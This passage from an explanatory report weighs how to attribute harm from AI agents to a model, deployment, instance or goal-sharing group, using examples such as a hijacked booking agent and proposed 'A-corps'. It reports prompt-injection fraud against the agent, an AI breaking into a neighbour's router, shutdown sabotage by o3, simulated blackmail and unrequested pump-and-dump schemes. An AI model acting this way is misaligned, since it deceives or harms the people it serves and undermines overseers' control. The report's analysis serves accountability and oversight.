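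Other agents have no single model to name. When an agent moves to a new model and keeps its records, as Zhao and Zhao's did, recalling the old model leaves any harmful instructions in those records in place. An agent can also use several models at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, calls the model a "decidedly suboptimal regulatory target." It argues that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that their risks increasingly come from the combination and the computing power behind it.

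SB 53 partly answers this by excluding harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not "materially contribute". An investigator could apply the same test to Calder by replacing one model at a time and repeating the task. If the agent still pays the fraudster whichever model reads the mail, the fault probably lies in the configuration, and recalling any one model would not fix it.

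### The users who did nothing wrong

Even a correctly identified model may be too large a unit to act against. A popular model can serve hundreds of millions of people, and nearly all of them, like the hospital's doctors, have done nothing wrong. A driver whose car needs a new brake pipe usually gets it back soon, but nobody can promise the hospital that the next round of training will remove the model's fault.

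The usual response is to restrict one capability. A developer that hosts the model can stop it from sending commands to other software for all customers, while still letting it answer questions. OpenAI's September pause made roughly this distinction. Article 93 likewise allows the Commission to ask for measures that reduce a risk without taking the model off the market.

This would spare the doctor who wants a summary of a medical paper, but not Calder's honest competitors, whose agents also need to pay hotels. A narrower block on payments alone would help the games studio, but the developer may not be able to recognise a payment if Calder has connected its bank through its own software.

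Restricting one version is more precise when an update introduced the fault, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Customers can return to the earlier weights if the developer still has them. If the fault comes from the original training run, all the versions may share it, and restricting one would not be enough.

A broad restriction is easier to justify when the possible harm is also widespread. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, losing service for a few weeks is minor by comparison. A regulator who withdrew the same model over a £9,000 fraud would do more harm than the fraudster, especially if Calder could solve the problem by restoring its telephone check.

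### Weights already downloaded

A developer can withdraw only the copies of a model that it still controls. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and can later remove the file from their own site but not from other people's machines. The European Commission treats a company that places a model on the market free of charge as the model's provider, so the company remains answerable to the Commission even though it cannot fully recall the model. A developer can also lose control of private weights through theft, which is one reason SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

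Hosting firms offer a partial remedy. Large models need more computing power than most people own, so many users of downloadable models rent it. A firm that offers a recalled model as a service knows what it is running and can stop. A firm that only rents out machines could compare the hashes of its customers' files with those of recalled models, if its contracts and the law allowed it, but a customer could evade this check by changing one number in the file, which would change the hash. Sites that distribute weights could also remove the model, which would slow its spread without affecting existing copies.

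Small models fall outside most of this. A model like the Qwens in the home-network story may run on a private machine that no hosting firm controls, and it may be below the 10²⁶ threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation might then be needed.

For downloadable weights, the best time to treat the model as the unit of attribution is before release. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish its report no later than the day it releases the weights. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. If the assessment misses a fault, the developer can warn users and publish a corrected version, but anyone who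 has the old file can choose to keep running it.

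## The case for the deployment or the single instance

Suppose a fraudster sends the same email to Calder's booking agent and to an agent that pays the hospital's bills. Both run on the same weights, but only Calder's agent sends the money. The weights can't explain the difference, so the cause is probably something Calder added, such as its instructions, its hotel file or the agent's bank access. If the payments stop once Calder restores its telephone rule, the deployment explains them better than the model does, and Calder can fix the problem without the developer's help.

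Other writers choose a smaller unit, the single instance. All forty of Calder's copies had the same instructions, but only the Lisbon instance had read the fraudster's email.

### An agent that outlives its model

Zhao and Zhao take the case for the deployment furthest, because they exclude the model from the agent. They define the lasting agent as *P* = (*I*, *M*, *B*). Identity (*I*) is a stored record of the agent's name, relationships and values. Memory (*M*) covers what the agent has learned and its unfinished work. The body (*B*) is the code, prompts, tools and policies, and the owner keeps numbered versions of them.

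The owner can replace everything else, including the model, the machine, the chat accounts through which people reach the agent, and the harness (the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its commands). After a simple move, the agent counts as the same one if its identity record and body are the same versions as before and its memory continues from the old memory. The owner may also deliberately change the identity or the code through an authorised and recorded process.

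To move an agent, the owner first stops the old copy from accepting work and raises a counter, so that cooperating software rejects anything the old copy attempts under the earlier number. The owner then saves the agent's state, checks it, connects the new model and accounts, loads the state and verifies it before work resumes. Zhao and Zhao insist that the old copy stay barred even if it later reconnects, because two copies can hold identical memories but only one has the authority to continue as the agent.

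They tested the design on working software. The agent they moved from Codex to Claude also moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, and from Slack to Telegram. It kept its 22 past task numbers throughout. In a later study, agents started a small calculation on OpenAI's Codex, finished it on a service called Muse and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs that never moved. In a separate trial, the researchers killed the Muse process before it replied. A replacement completed the task once, and the software rejected a late reply that carried the dead process's request code.

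These were simple sums that needed no tools, and a human operator relayed the messages to Muse, so the results are poor evidence about how an agent would treat a fraudster's email after a move.

The definition still matters for attribution. Suppose Calder switches to another developer's model the day after the fraud. For Zhao and Zhao, the booking agent that paid the fraudster still exists, with the false account number in its memory. A bank that had suspended the agent would have a reason to keep it suspended, and Calder couldn't clear the agent's record by switching models.

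Someone who favours the model as the unit of attribution would object that if the old weights were too obedient, the switch has fixed the fault. Zhao and Zhao's definition doesn't settle this, because they treat behaviour separately. An authorised successor may behave differently from its predecessor, and an unauthorised copy may answer every question about its identity correctly. The bank would have to test the agent again to find out whether the fault is gone.

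It also couldn't rely on asking the agent to identify itself. Zhao and Zhao warn that a fresh session may answer with the name of its model, host or chat account. They consider checks on the stored files more direct evidence, which is relevant to the unclaimed "Claude" in the home-network story.

### Accounts that outlast processes

Microsoft and Amazon sell platforms that make a similar separation. An agent can have its own account, called an agent identity, in Microsoft's account directory, Entra. According to Microsoft, the account has a permanent identifier, a display name that can change, and optionally a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. The credentials belong to a blueprint, a template for all agents of one kind, rather than to the account. Microsoft uses them to request the access tokens that let an agent into other systems.

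Microsoft's example is a sales assistant that a company deploys separately for North America, South America, start-ups and other parts of its business. Each agent gets its own identity, and an administrator can disable all of them together through the blueprint. In this report's terms, each identity corresponds to a deployment and the blueprint to a family of deployments. If Calder registered its booking agent once, all forty copies would share one identity.

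The match isn't exact. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, unpublished agents in the same project share one identity, and an agent gets its own only when it is published. Microsoft advises customers to treat the shared identity as a wider risk. An identity lasts as long as the project or application it belongs to, no matter how many conversations take place in that time.

Similarly, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, automatically creates an identity for each agent a customer deploys on its AgentCore service. According to AWS's *Manage workload identities with AgentCore Identity*, these identities are stored in a central directory and do not depend on any particular infrastructure.

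The processes underneath last for much less time. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* explains that each user session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual computer with separate memory and files. When the session ends, AWS shuts down the microVM and wipes its memory. A later request with the same session number starts a new environment, so anything the agent needs later must be stored in a separate memory service. AWS has since added an option that loosens this isolation. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that agents can now call one another within a shared session and use the same host and file system, under the same identity controls.

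Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* covers agent identities in one organisation's part of the directory, its "tenant". A disabled agent identity can no longer receive tokens or authenticate to other systems, but its record stays in the directory, where an investigator can read it. Disabling it does not affect the model's weights, Calder's other agents or other customers' agents. All forty copies of the booking agent would lose access to any system that requires those tokens. If Calder's bank accepts a separate payment key, disabling the identity would not cancel that key.

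An administrator can also set a policy that blocks tokens for every agent identity in the organisation. Some agents have a second account, like those human employees use, and a separate policy covers these accounts. Microsoft recommends first trying the policies in a mode that only reports what they would block, because enforcing them may make running agents fail, sometimes without an obvious error.

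Microsoft also monitors agent identities for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in sign-ins, and warns administrators when it finds any. They can dismiss the warning, confirm that the agent is compromised, or disable the agent. The warning applies to the whole identity, so if an attacker hijacked one copy of Calder's agent, all forty copies would come under suspicion.

### One hijacked copy

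In a different attack, an email gets the Lisbon instance to send scans of its travellers' passports to a fake hotel. The other thirty-nine copies did not receive the email, and its contents cannot reach them because the Lisbon instance saved nothing to the shared file. If Calder disabled the whole deployment to stop that one copy, it would also strand the other thirty-nine tour groups.

Ordinary identity checks would not pick out the Lisbon instance, because a hijacked copy passes every check that the other copies pass. Otsuka and colleagues point out that when an attacker takes over an agent mid-session, its token still carries a valid signature and its model hash still matches.

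Chan and colleagues would give each instance an ID of its own. They compare it to the tail number on an aircraft, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to that aircraft's maintenance history. The ID has two parts: an identifier, which names the system and then the instance, and a set of attributes. They suggest starting with three attributes:

- a system card, which describes the system and its test results
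- a database of earlier incidents involving the system
- the IDs of the instances this one came from and the instances it created.

An ID could also include the standing instructions or the contents of external memory, with some details hidden from most readers. The user's name, for example, might be available only to the authorities.

The deployer would issue the ID, because it can see each new session begin. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for a company that runs AI systems for users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Calder is a deployer in the sense used in this report, but it sits between the company that hosts the model and the hotels. For chains like this, Chan and colleagues recommend that the firm in the middle pass on the ID it receives or link to it. A session that a user saves and reopens would keep its ID, since its past incidents may still explain its behaviour. People who run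 models on their own machines would need another issuer, and Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

They illustrate the benefit with an agent that recommends films and products but malfunctions and begins to spam discussion forums and overload other services. Each service can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent can still move on to the next one. If the agent has an ID, the services can all report it to the deployer, which sees several complaints about one instance and can shut it down.

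The same reports would help Calder decide how much to shut down. If a hotel and a ferry company both complain about the Lisbon instance, Calder can end that instance and leave the others running. If twenty complaints involve twenty different instances, the fault is more likely to be in something they share, such as the hotel file, the instructions or the weights. Instance IDs are therefore useful even to someone who thinks the deployment is usually the right unit.

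In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) extend the proposal to agents that act in the world. They count an instance's history, tools and memory as part of it. They compare its ID to the process number in an operating system, which lets a computer restrict one running program without affecting the others. The ID could also carry certificates about, for example, which tools the instance can use or how much it may do without human approval.

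A certificate could help detect a hijacked instance before anyone complains. In a case described in the 2024 paper, an auditor reads an instance's history, looks for planted instructions and adds a certificate to the ID if it finds none. The hotel would then know something about the instance it was dealing with, but the auditor would have to read the whole conversation, and the certificate would go out of date as soon as the next email arrived. Chan and colleagues mention in a footnote that identifiers could be narrower still, referring to an instance between two points in time. That would distinguish the Lisbon instance booking rooms at nine o'clock from the same instance taking orders from a fraudster at eleven.

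Such detailed tracking could let a business follow one person's agent from service to service, much as businesses use cookies to track people between websites. Attackers could use leaked activity records to choose valuable targets. An ID is also of little use until the hotels and banks an agent deals with recognise it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited trials, mainly for agents that make financial transactions or contact people. Services could slow down agents without IDs but should still admit them.

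### Four levels of identity

Much of the confusion between deployments and instances comes from the word "identity", which can refer to either. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels, and the last column of the table lists the equivalent terms used here.

| Level | What it identifies | Typical evidence | How long it lasts | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the trained weights, their architecture and their origin | model card or weight hash | until someone retrains the model | model |
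| Agent | a model set up with instructions, a persona and tools | agent card or a hash of the instructions | a session or task | deployment |
| Workload | one running process, container or service | a certificate issued to that process | briefly | the process that runs an instance |
| Delegated | authority that comes from a person or organisation | a token that records the authority | as long as the grant | the link to the principal |

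The instance has no row of its own. The workload level comes closest, but one conversation can pass through several processes, and a certificate for a process doesn't show what the conversation contains. The agent level is partly a deployment and partly an instance, since Otsuka and colleagues include the agent's state while running and give it the lifespan of a session or task. Microsoft's agent identities last much longer. Amazon's term can also mislead, because an AWS "workload identity" belongs to a deployed agent and so fits the agent row better than the workload row.

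The delegated level differs from the other three because it describes where authority comes from, not what acted. A model, an agent or a workload can each hold authority delegated by somebody, and the case for the principal depends on that connection.

The table shows why a firm could have good identity records and still be unable to explain the passport theft. Calder might be able to prove which weights were running, under which instructions, on which machine and with whose authority. But all four answers could be the same for the Lisbon instance and for a sibling instance that had no part in the theft, so Calder would still need the conversation history.

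### When the instance has ended

Banning an instance has no effect if it no longer exists, and an instance may be gone before anyone starts looking for it. If Calder's agent ran on AgentCore, the microVM that sent the passports would disappear at the end of the session.

Chan and colleagues can reply that an ID may outlast its instance. Banks have to keep records for set periods after a transaction, and a deployer could similarly keep an instance's record for a period that depends on storage costs and the kind of work. The investigator could then read the email that misled the Lisbon instance after the instance had ended. The instance would therefore still be usable as a unit for explaining harm, though it would remain a poor target for a ban.

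Siblings that carry on the plan are harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues rely on the links between an instance and its descendants. In their example, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different providers, to make scam telephone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might have found the same user by tracing internet addresses, and that the IDs would then mainly have saved time.

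A user can break the links by copying an old conversation into a new session by hand. The deployer could search for sessions with similar contents, but it would have to inspect its customers' conversations, which Chan and colleagues would reserve for high-stakes uses.

Shared memory is a bigger problem in Calder's case. Its forty copies started separately, so links between ancestors and descendants would not connect them. In the £9,000 fraud, the false account number reached the other copies through the hotel file. Chan and colleagues treat instances as independent unless they interact or affect something they share, and these copies shared the file. If each ID listed the memory its instance had loaded, Calder could find every copy that had read the false number. But stopping those copies would mean stopping nearly everything that used the file, which is close to stopping the deployment.

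Where the harmful instruction is stored therefore matters more than where it first arrived. If it exists only in one conversation, Calder can end that instance. If an instance has written it to the file, Calder has to suspend the deployment or at least correct the file. In the first hour, Calder may not know which has happened. When Calder can't reverse the payments, it would be safer to suspend all forty copies, check their histories and restart the unaffected ones.

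### When the deployment comes back

The weakness of disabling a deployment is that someone can rebuild it. Microsoft observes that agents can be "quickly created and destroyed." Anyone who kept the instructions, code and hotel file could restart the booking agent under a new identifier, perhaps within minutes. A bank that had blocked the old identifier would not recognise the new one.

Supporters of the deployment can answer that an agent recreated under a new name does not regain its old permissions. When a Foundry agent receives its own identity on publication, an administrator has to grant it access to each resource again. Someone at Calder would likewise have to give a recreated booking agent access to the company's systems. This requirement hinders an agent that tries to recreate itself, or an employee who restores it without asking, but not an administrator who wants the agent back.

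Calder could also refuse tokens to all agent identities. Microsoft says this policy covers identities created after it takes effect, so the agent could not avoid it by getting a new identity, but the policy would also stop every other agent at Calder. Less drastically, Calder could take away people's permission to create agent identities. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents on general-purpose application accounts, which administrators find harder to tell apart from other software.

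Zhao and Zhao offer another answer. They hold that a stable name is not enough to identify an agent, so if the new agent has the old one's memory, code and identity record, an investigator can treat it as a copy, whatever its owner calls it. But their method of tracing an agent relies on honest records of each change, and someone evading a ban will not keep them. The evader can also rewrite the instructions and delete part of the memory. Changing one word of the instructions changes their hash, so the investigator would have to judge how similar the two agents are, and Zhao and Zhao give no threshold for that.

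All these answers are weaker once the agent leaves the organisation that disabled it. A Microsoft agent identity can receive tokens only in the tenant where it was created. If Calder expels a dishonest contractor and his agent, the contractor can set up the same agent with another provider, where Calder's administrators have no control over it. Instance IDs would not solve this either, because the new provider would issue new ones. The old and new deployments would still share the contractor and the goal he gave the agent.

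## The case for the group of AIs that share a goal

Calder's expelled contractor could run his agent with two providers at once, on different models and under different identifiers. An investigator who goes by weights, deployment or instance would count two agents. Arbel and colleagues would first ask what each one is working towards, and would count a single agent if both are trying to get money out of Calder's customers and either will step aside when the other has a better chance.

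This way of counting, called thick identity, sorts AIs into lasting units, each with a stable and coherent set of goals. A unit might be one instance, forty copies, or a mixture of models from rival developers. A fork that adopted a different goal would leave the group but remain in the same lineage.

Here, a system has a goal if it acts in complex ways that tend to bring about some state of affairs, and tries another way when one fails. Saying that a system has a goal does not imply that it has feelings or is conscious.

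### Decisions that nobody reviews

The argument begins with how much people leave to an agent. Someone who asks an AI to organise a poetry reading usually has not thought about the venue, the guest list or what to do if two readers are free on different days. The agent decides these details, and the user looks at the result.

An agent's goals come from several sources. Arbel and colleagues list the training text, the rewards for acceptable answers and for solving problems with checkable solutions, the deployer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent encounters as it works. Nobody controls or observes the whole mixture. They compare training to teaching a puppy not to urinate indoors, where the puppy may learn only not to do it in the living room. Their examples of unwanted results include trading agents that developed pump-and-dump schemes without being asked, and simulations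 in which leading models attempted blackmail.

A sanction can change what such a system does, because an agent already adjusts to obstacles, for instance by moving its work to another computer when the first is slow. A fine that made its goal harder to reach would be another obstacle. The agent has to know about the penalty, but it doesn't have to respect the law or have been trained on it.

Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which language models face changing legal penalties, and they invite sceptics to try it. The simulation is limited evidence for their argument, which concerns agents that may lose real assets, perhaps months after the act, when the instance that acted has ended. A model's response to a simulated penalty does not show that it would plan around such a loss.

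### Anna and Betty

If sanctions work by obstructing a goal, they have to fall on whatever holds the goal. Arbel and colleagues explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, so fining Anna or sending her to ethics classes does nothing to restrain Betty. The law has to treat the twins as two people and punish Betty for what she does.

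Now suppose that both twins want the same thing, and neither minds which of them gets it. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. She may also give Betty all her property before a court can seize it. Even a court that identifies the right twin every time will fail to deter them, because the other twin remains free to pursue what both want. To deter them, the law has to treat the twins as one and punish both.

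Courts have occasionally held both twins responsible for lack of evidence about which one was. In a Brazilian paternity case that Arbel and colleagues mention, a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. The court did not need to decide whether the brothers shared a goal, whereas under thick identity attribution would depend entirely on that.

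Two AIs share a goal in this sense, and so form one agent, only if each treats the other's success as equal to its own. Wanting the same kind of thing is not enough. Two rival travel companies may each have an agent that tries to fill coaches to Lisbon, but neither agent gets closer to its goal when the other sells a seat. Philosophers call such goals "indexical" because they refer to the one who has them. For example, a climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend gets there.

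This is why Arbel and colleagues do not identify an AI by its weights alone. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models had acted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise will make a model less likely to resist shutdown only if what Anthropic preserves shares the model's goals. If the goal is to finish one user's project in a single conversation, storing the weights does not preserve that goal.

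### Why the groups are hard to find

Anna and Betty are easy to classify because the story includes their preferences. An investigator looking at AIs has no such help, and Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why the groups are hard to pick out:

- An agent can start a swarm of copies, and it is very difficult to tell whether seventeen copies hold one set of beliefs and desires or seventeen.
- Models from different developers work together, so the maker's name doesn't mark the edge of a group.
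- An agent can change piece by piece, through new weights, new instructions and new context, until nothing of the original remains. Philosophers ask the same question about the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the crew replaces one at a time.
- Some instances last for a single task and others for years, which makes it hard to frame a general rule.
- Copying can carry over more or less of the original, and two branches may each inherit a different part of it.
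- Nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its weights. Investigators have to infer them from behaviour, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

The most serious difficulty is that investigators can't read an AI's goals from its weights. If they could, they could work through most of the other difficulties case by case. Arbel and colleagues therefore give up on identifying the groups from outside and propose a legal form that would give AIs a reason to sort themselves into groups. Nobody would have to know the AIs' goals, or even how many AIs there are.

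### A company that AIs run

An A-corp, short for "algorithmic corporation", is a proposed legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once it was recorded in a public register. Each A-corp would have a unique number, because names are easy to confuse.

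To set up an A-corp, the owner would give an AI manager a master key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. The register would hold a matching public key, so a bank could check a signature in a fraction of a second without learning the master key. Whoever holds the master key could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could also give other AIs tokens that limit what they can do, how much they can spend and for how long, and could revoke those tokens.

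The law would count every act under the key or a token as the A-corp's own. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would recognise no separate agent inside it to blame. A bank would not need to decide whether the AI that wrote on Monday is the one that wrote on Tuesday.

Arbel and colleagues apply this to the seventeen copies in their home-network story. The Claude that the householder started holds the master key to "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" and gives out tokens:

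| Holder | What the token allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | inspecting the network settings | changing them |
| Instance 5 | investigating optimisation services | spending money without permission |
| Instance 12 | authorising purchases up to $100 | larger purchases |
| The GPT-7 modules | reading the settings in order to give advice | acting for the A-corp |
| The Qwens | viewing nearby routers and taking notes | everything else |

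Suppose instance 12 finds a signal booster for $60. It signs the order with its token, the seller checks the signature and the limit, and the sale goes through. An order for a $140 booster would exceed the limit and fail, and instance 12 would have to ask the manager. If the $60 booster turns out to be stolen, an investigator can trace the signature from the token to the master key, then to the A-corp, and then to the householder. The A-corp cannot defend itself by saying that instance 12 was only supposed to buy legal equipment.

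If the limit is worded to apply only to each purchase, fifty purchases of $100 could still add up to $5,000, so a careful manager would also cap the total.

A harder problem is that the crime in the story was a break-in, which involved no purchase. A neighbour's router lets in anyone who enters the default password, without checking for a token. A Qwen whose token allows it only to take notes could still get in, and would leave no signature. Arbel and colleagues write that without its certificate an A-corp has legally done nothing. Taken literally, that would excuse the A-corp from the offence the FBI came to investigate. A legislature could fill this gap by also attributing to an A-corp anything that holders of its tokens do on computers it pays for, but investigators would then have to prove which AI was running where.

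### How a group is supposed to form

The A-corp is meant to turn many AIs into a single agent. The idea rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, which is that an AI needs resources whatever its goal is, above all the computing power it runs on. The A-corp owns those resources, so the AIs in charge have more to work with when it makes good bargains and less when it pays damages. If it runs out of money, they stop running.

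If a manager in this position shares the master key with an AI that has other goals, that AI also gains full control and can spend everything on those goals. The manager can't sue, because the law doesn't recognize that it exists. So the manager should give broad powers only to AIs that it is confident share its goals.

For example, suppose one Claude is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and holds the master key. A second Claude, instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for a share of the control. The first can't tell whether the second would accept any flight or would fight for Copenhagen. It might first let the second research taxis to the airport, then let it book one, and extend its powers further if all goes well. The second has a reason to accept, since it can do nothing without resources. Even an AI with quite different aims could work for an A-corp under a narrow token,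 and in return the A-corp could let it use some computing power as it liked.

Managers will misjudge some of their helpers, but Arbel and colleagues expect selection to weed out A-corps whose leading AIs have conflicting goals. If two AIs with opposed goals each had full control of an A-corp, each would rush to spend the A-corp's money before the other did, and it would soon go bankrupt. The surviving A-corps would be those whose leading AIs work toward the same goals, and developers and users would learn which models run an A-corp well.

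Arbel and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the incentives in a footnote. The human owner can take an A-corp's profits as dividends and close it down, so an AI that has earned money for it may gain nothing. They think owners might rationally leave their AIs something to spend, as a kind of salary. The incentives also weaken if the owner refills the account after every fine, because the AIs then lose little and the owner bears the fine, as would happen if the principal were the unit of attribution.

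Selection removes A-corps that run out of money, but not those that break the law profitably. A well-organised group that defrauds travellers and escapes detection would survive. Whether coherent A-corps also obey the law depends on how often investigators catch them breaking it and how much they then stand to lose.

### What the owners stand to lose

Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so that someone who put £20,000 into an A-corp could ordinarily lose that money but not their house. One reason is that heavier liability would not deter careful principals. The other is that limited liability would persuade people to use A-corps when they might otherwise use agents that nobody can trace.

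Courts could still make owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") if an A-corp had too little capital, if the owner mixed the company's money with their own, or if the company served to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the wrong, or carelessly built the AI that did it, would also be liable. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept wider liability for owners if experience showed a need for it.

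Deterring fraud by an A-corp depends heavily on the rule about capital. Suppose an A-corp could gain £9,000 by a fraud and investigators catch one such fraud in ten. The fraud is unprofitable on average only if the loss on being caught, including the money returned, is more than £90,000 (£9,000 ÷ 0.1). An A-corp with £20,000 cannot lose that much, so a manager that weighed only the money would go ahead. A minimum capital requirement would help, but it would have to rise with the harm that an A-corp could do, and keeping £90,000 idle would make a hotel-booking agent expensive to run.

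Victims could also be worse off than they are now. If Calder moved its booking agent into an A-corp and travellers contracted with the A-corp, they might have a claim on only £20,000 instead of on all of Calder's assets.

### Do AIs have goals that last?

The threat of a sanction next year can restrain an AI today only if the AI will still have the same goal then. The evidence that Arbel and colleagues offer, such as the blackmail and the trading schemes, shows that AIs pursue goals nobody asked for, but not that they keep those goals over time.

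Some of the evidence suggests the opposite. In tests by Palisade Research, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers replaced an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down" with one about allowing the machine to be shut down, o3 resisted less. The other models tested did not show this effect. Still, if changing a few words can alter what a model seems to protect, it is hard to say what a penalty would have to threaten.

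The best reply in defense of A-corps is that they would help create the stability they need. An AI that squandered its A-corp's funds on a passing aim would soon run out of money. Developers could also train AIs inside A-corps and reward them according to how well the A-corp did. Both are untested predictions, because no A-corp exists.

The instructions and stored memory that a deployer sets up are a simpler source of stability. All forty copies of Calder's agent work from the same instructions and will still have them next month. But to the extent that goals come from the instructions, the group of AIs that share a goal is often just the deployment, which is much easier to identify. Thick identity would be worth the extra difficulty mainly when copies of one deployment develop different goals, or when AIs from several deployments work together, as the Claudes and Qwens did.

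### One AI outside, or one AI with many A-corps

An AI could try to operate without an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect it to have trouble buying computing power, because a seller can sue an A-corp that doesn't pay but has no such protection with an unregistered AI. They say escaped weights without resources are like DNA in a test tube.

They don't think the market would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. Some AIs would present false credentials, buyers of illegal goods prefer anonymity, and other businesses would rather not ask for credentials. They would therefore require AIs that take economically significant actions to register, and require businesses to check the registration. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, health care and driving.

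Like refusals by hotels and payment companies, these rules would hinder an AI that has to buy what it needs, but not one that runs on its user's own computer or on machines it has broken into.

The opposite strategy is to open many A-corps, commit a fraud through one, and move on to the next. Arbel and colleagues reply in a footnote that each A-corp costs money to register and fund, and that splitting up makes a business harder to run. They give the example of AT&T, which has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. This reasoning fits honest businesses, but fraudsters already put up with the inconvenience of shell companies, and an AI could do the paperwork faster.

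Two such A-corps would be in the same position as Anna and Betty. If each is content for the other to succeed, one can take the blame while the other keeps the money. If they have the same owner, the register would show it, and a court could recover property that one had transferred to the other to keep it from creditors. If they have different owners but their AIs have come to cooperate, the register would show two unrelated companies. A court would then have to work out from the outside whether they share a goal, which the A-corp was supposed to make unnecessary.

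### LoPucki's case for a ban

By contrast, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), as Arbel and colleagues summarise it, argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, on the ground that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also expected these businesses to move to whichever country regulated them least.

Arbel and colleagues answer that an AI without a company is the better criminal tool, because nobody can name it or seize its assets. To deal with A-corps that register abroad, they would have large countries control things that every A-corp needs, such as computing power and access to American customers. But a country with that much control could also use it to enforce LoPucki's ban, so this reply doesn't favor either proposal. The choice depends more on whether honest businesses will want AIs to run companies. When LoPucki wrote, there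 was little sign that they would. If many do, a ban would prevent more legitimate business, and people would have more reason to evade it.

A related worry is that an AI might behave well only until its A-corp was rich enough for fines not to matter. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with hidden aims would gather resources anyway, and that the authorities can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets. They add that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order they trade under. The reply about confiscation is stronger than the one about other A-corps, though it works only if somebody notices in time.

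### Argentina's automated companies

The idea reached a legislature on 29 May 2026, when Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would create "automated companies", according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three authors. President Javier Milei promoted them in the Financial Times as "non-human corporations".

The bill would involve more people than that name suggests. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* (July 2026) reports that an automated company would need a human administrator and would be liable for damage its AI caused. The bill would also allow a separate kind of company that runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this kind would need a human legal representative and a human promoter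 with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Human shareholders would be optional. An A-corp would instead require human owners and have no human managers.

Accounts of the original text differ. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who found that it allowed AI agents to make up a company's board. Both accounts may be right if AIs could make the decisions while a human represented the company. According to C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs*, more than thirty civil-society organisations read it in roughly that way and asked the Senate to delete Article 14, which creates automated companies. They objected that a legal representative would be formally responsible for what automated systems decided, while an algorithm cannot be held financially or criminally liable.

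The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar objection. tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?* (June 2026) reports his warning that the threat of prison cannot deter an AI, and Milei's answer that the state could tax, penalise or close such a company. Ordinary companies can't go to prison either, but fines restrain them because the people in charge have something to lose. So Milei's answer works only if some version of the resource constraint thesis is true.

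In the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcome the rule that the company must pay but think victims would struggle to use it. Article 14 would require a company to state in its charter that it is automated and to put the word "Automatizada" in its name. The article doesn't provide for a register of keys or disclosure of who ultimately owns the company, so a victim might never learn which company's agent did the damage. Arbel also told CNA that the agents should carry a digital ID.

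The Argentine government's own account gives some support to LoPucki's fear about lax jurisdictions. A representative of the presidential spokesperson's office told CNA that the aim was to make Argentina attractive to automated companies.

The bill has since moved towards making a person answerable. The Senate resumed its committee debate in August (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*). That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced an amendment to require responsible humans in automated companies, according to iProfesional. The bill had not become law by 28 September, when Culshaw reported that technology analysts were calling it a leap into the void (2026, *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*).

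## Whether copies and forks remain the same agent

A company keeps one name in the register however many copies of its agent it runs. Anyone who wants to bar or trust a particular instance has to know whether those copies are one agent or several, and the register doesn't include that information. Suppose a hotel catches Calder's Lisbon instance in a lie and refuses to deal with it again. If Calder's software forked that instance an hour earlier, the hotel needs to know whether its refusal covers both branches.

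Philosophers have worked on the human version of this problem for decades, using hypothetical cases because no human being has ever split. They distinguish similarity from strict identity, which is the relation a thing has only to itself. For example, two new coins may be exactly alike without being the same coin.

An original cannot be strictly identical to two successors that differ from each other. Call the original *O* and its successors *A* and *B*. If *O* = *A* and *O* = *B*, then *A* = *B*, so everything true of *A* is also true of *B*. But once *A* has sent an email that *B* has not sent, they differ, so *O* cannot be identical to both.

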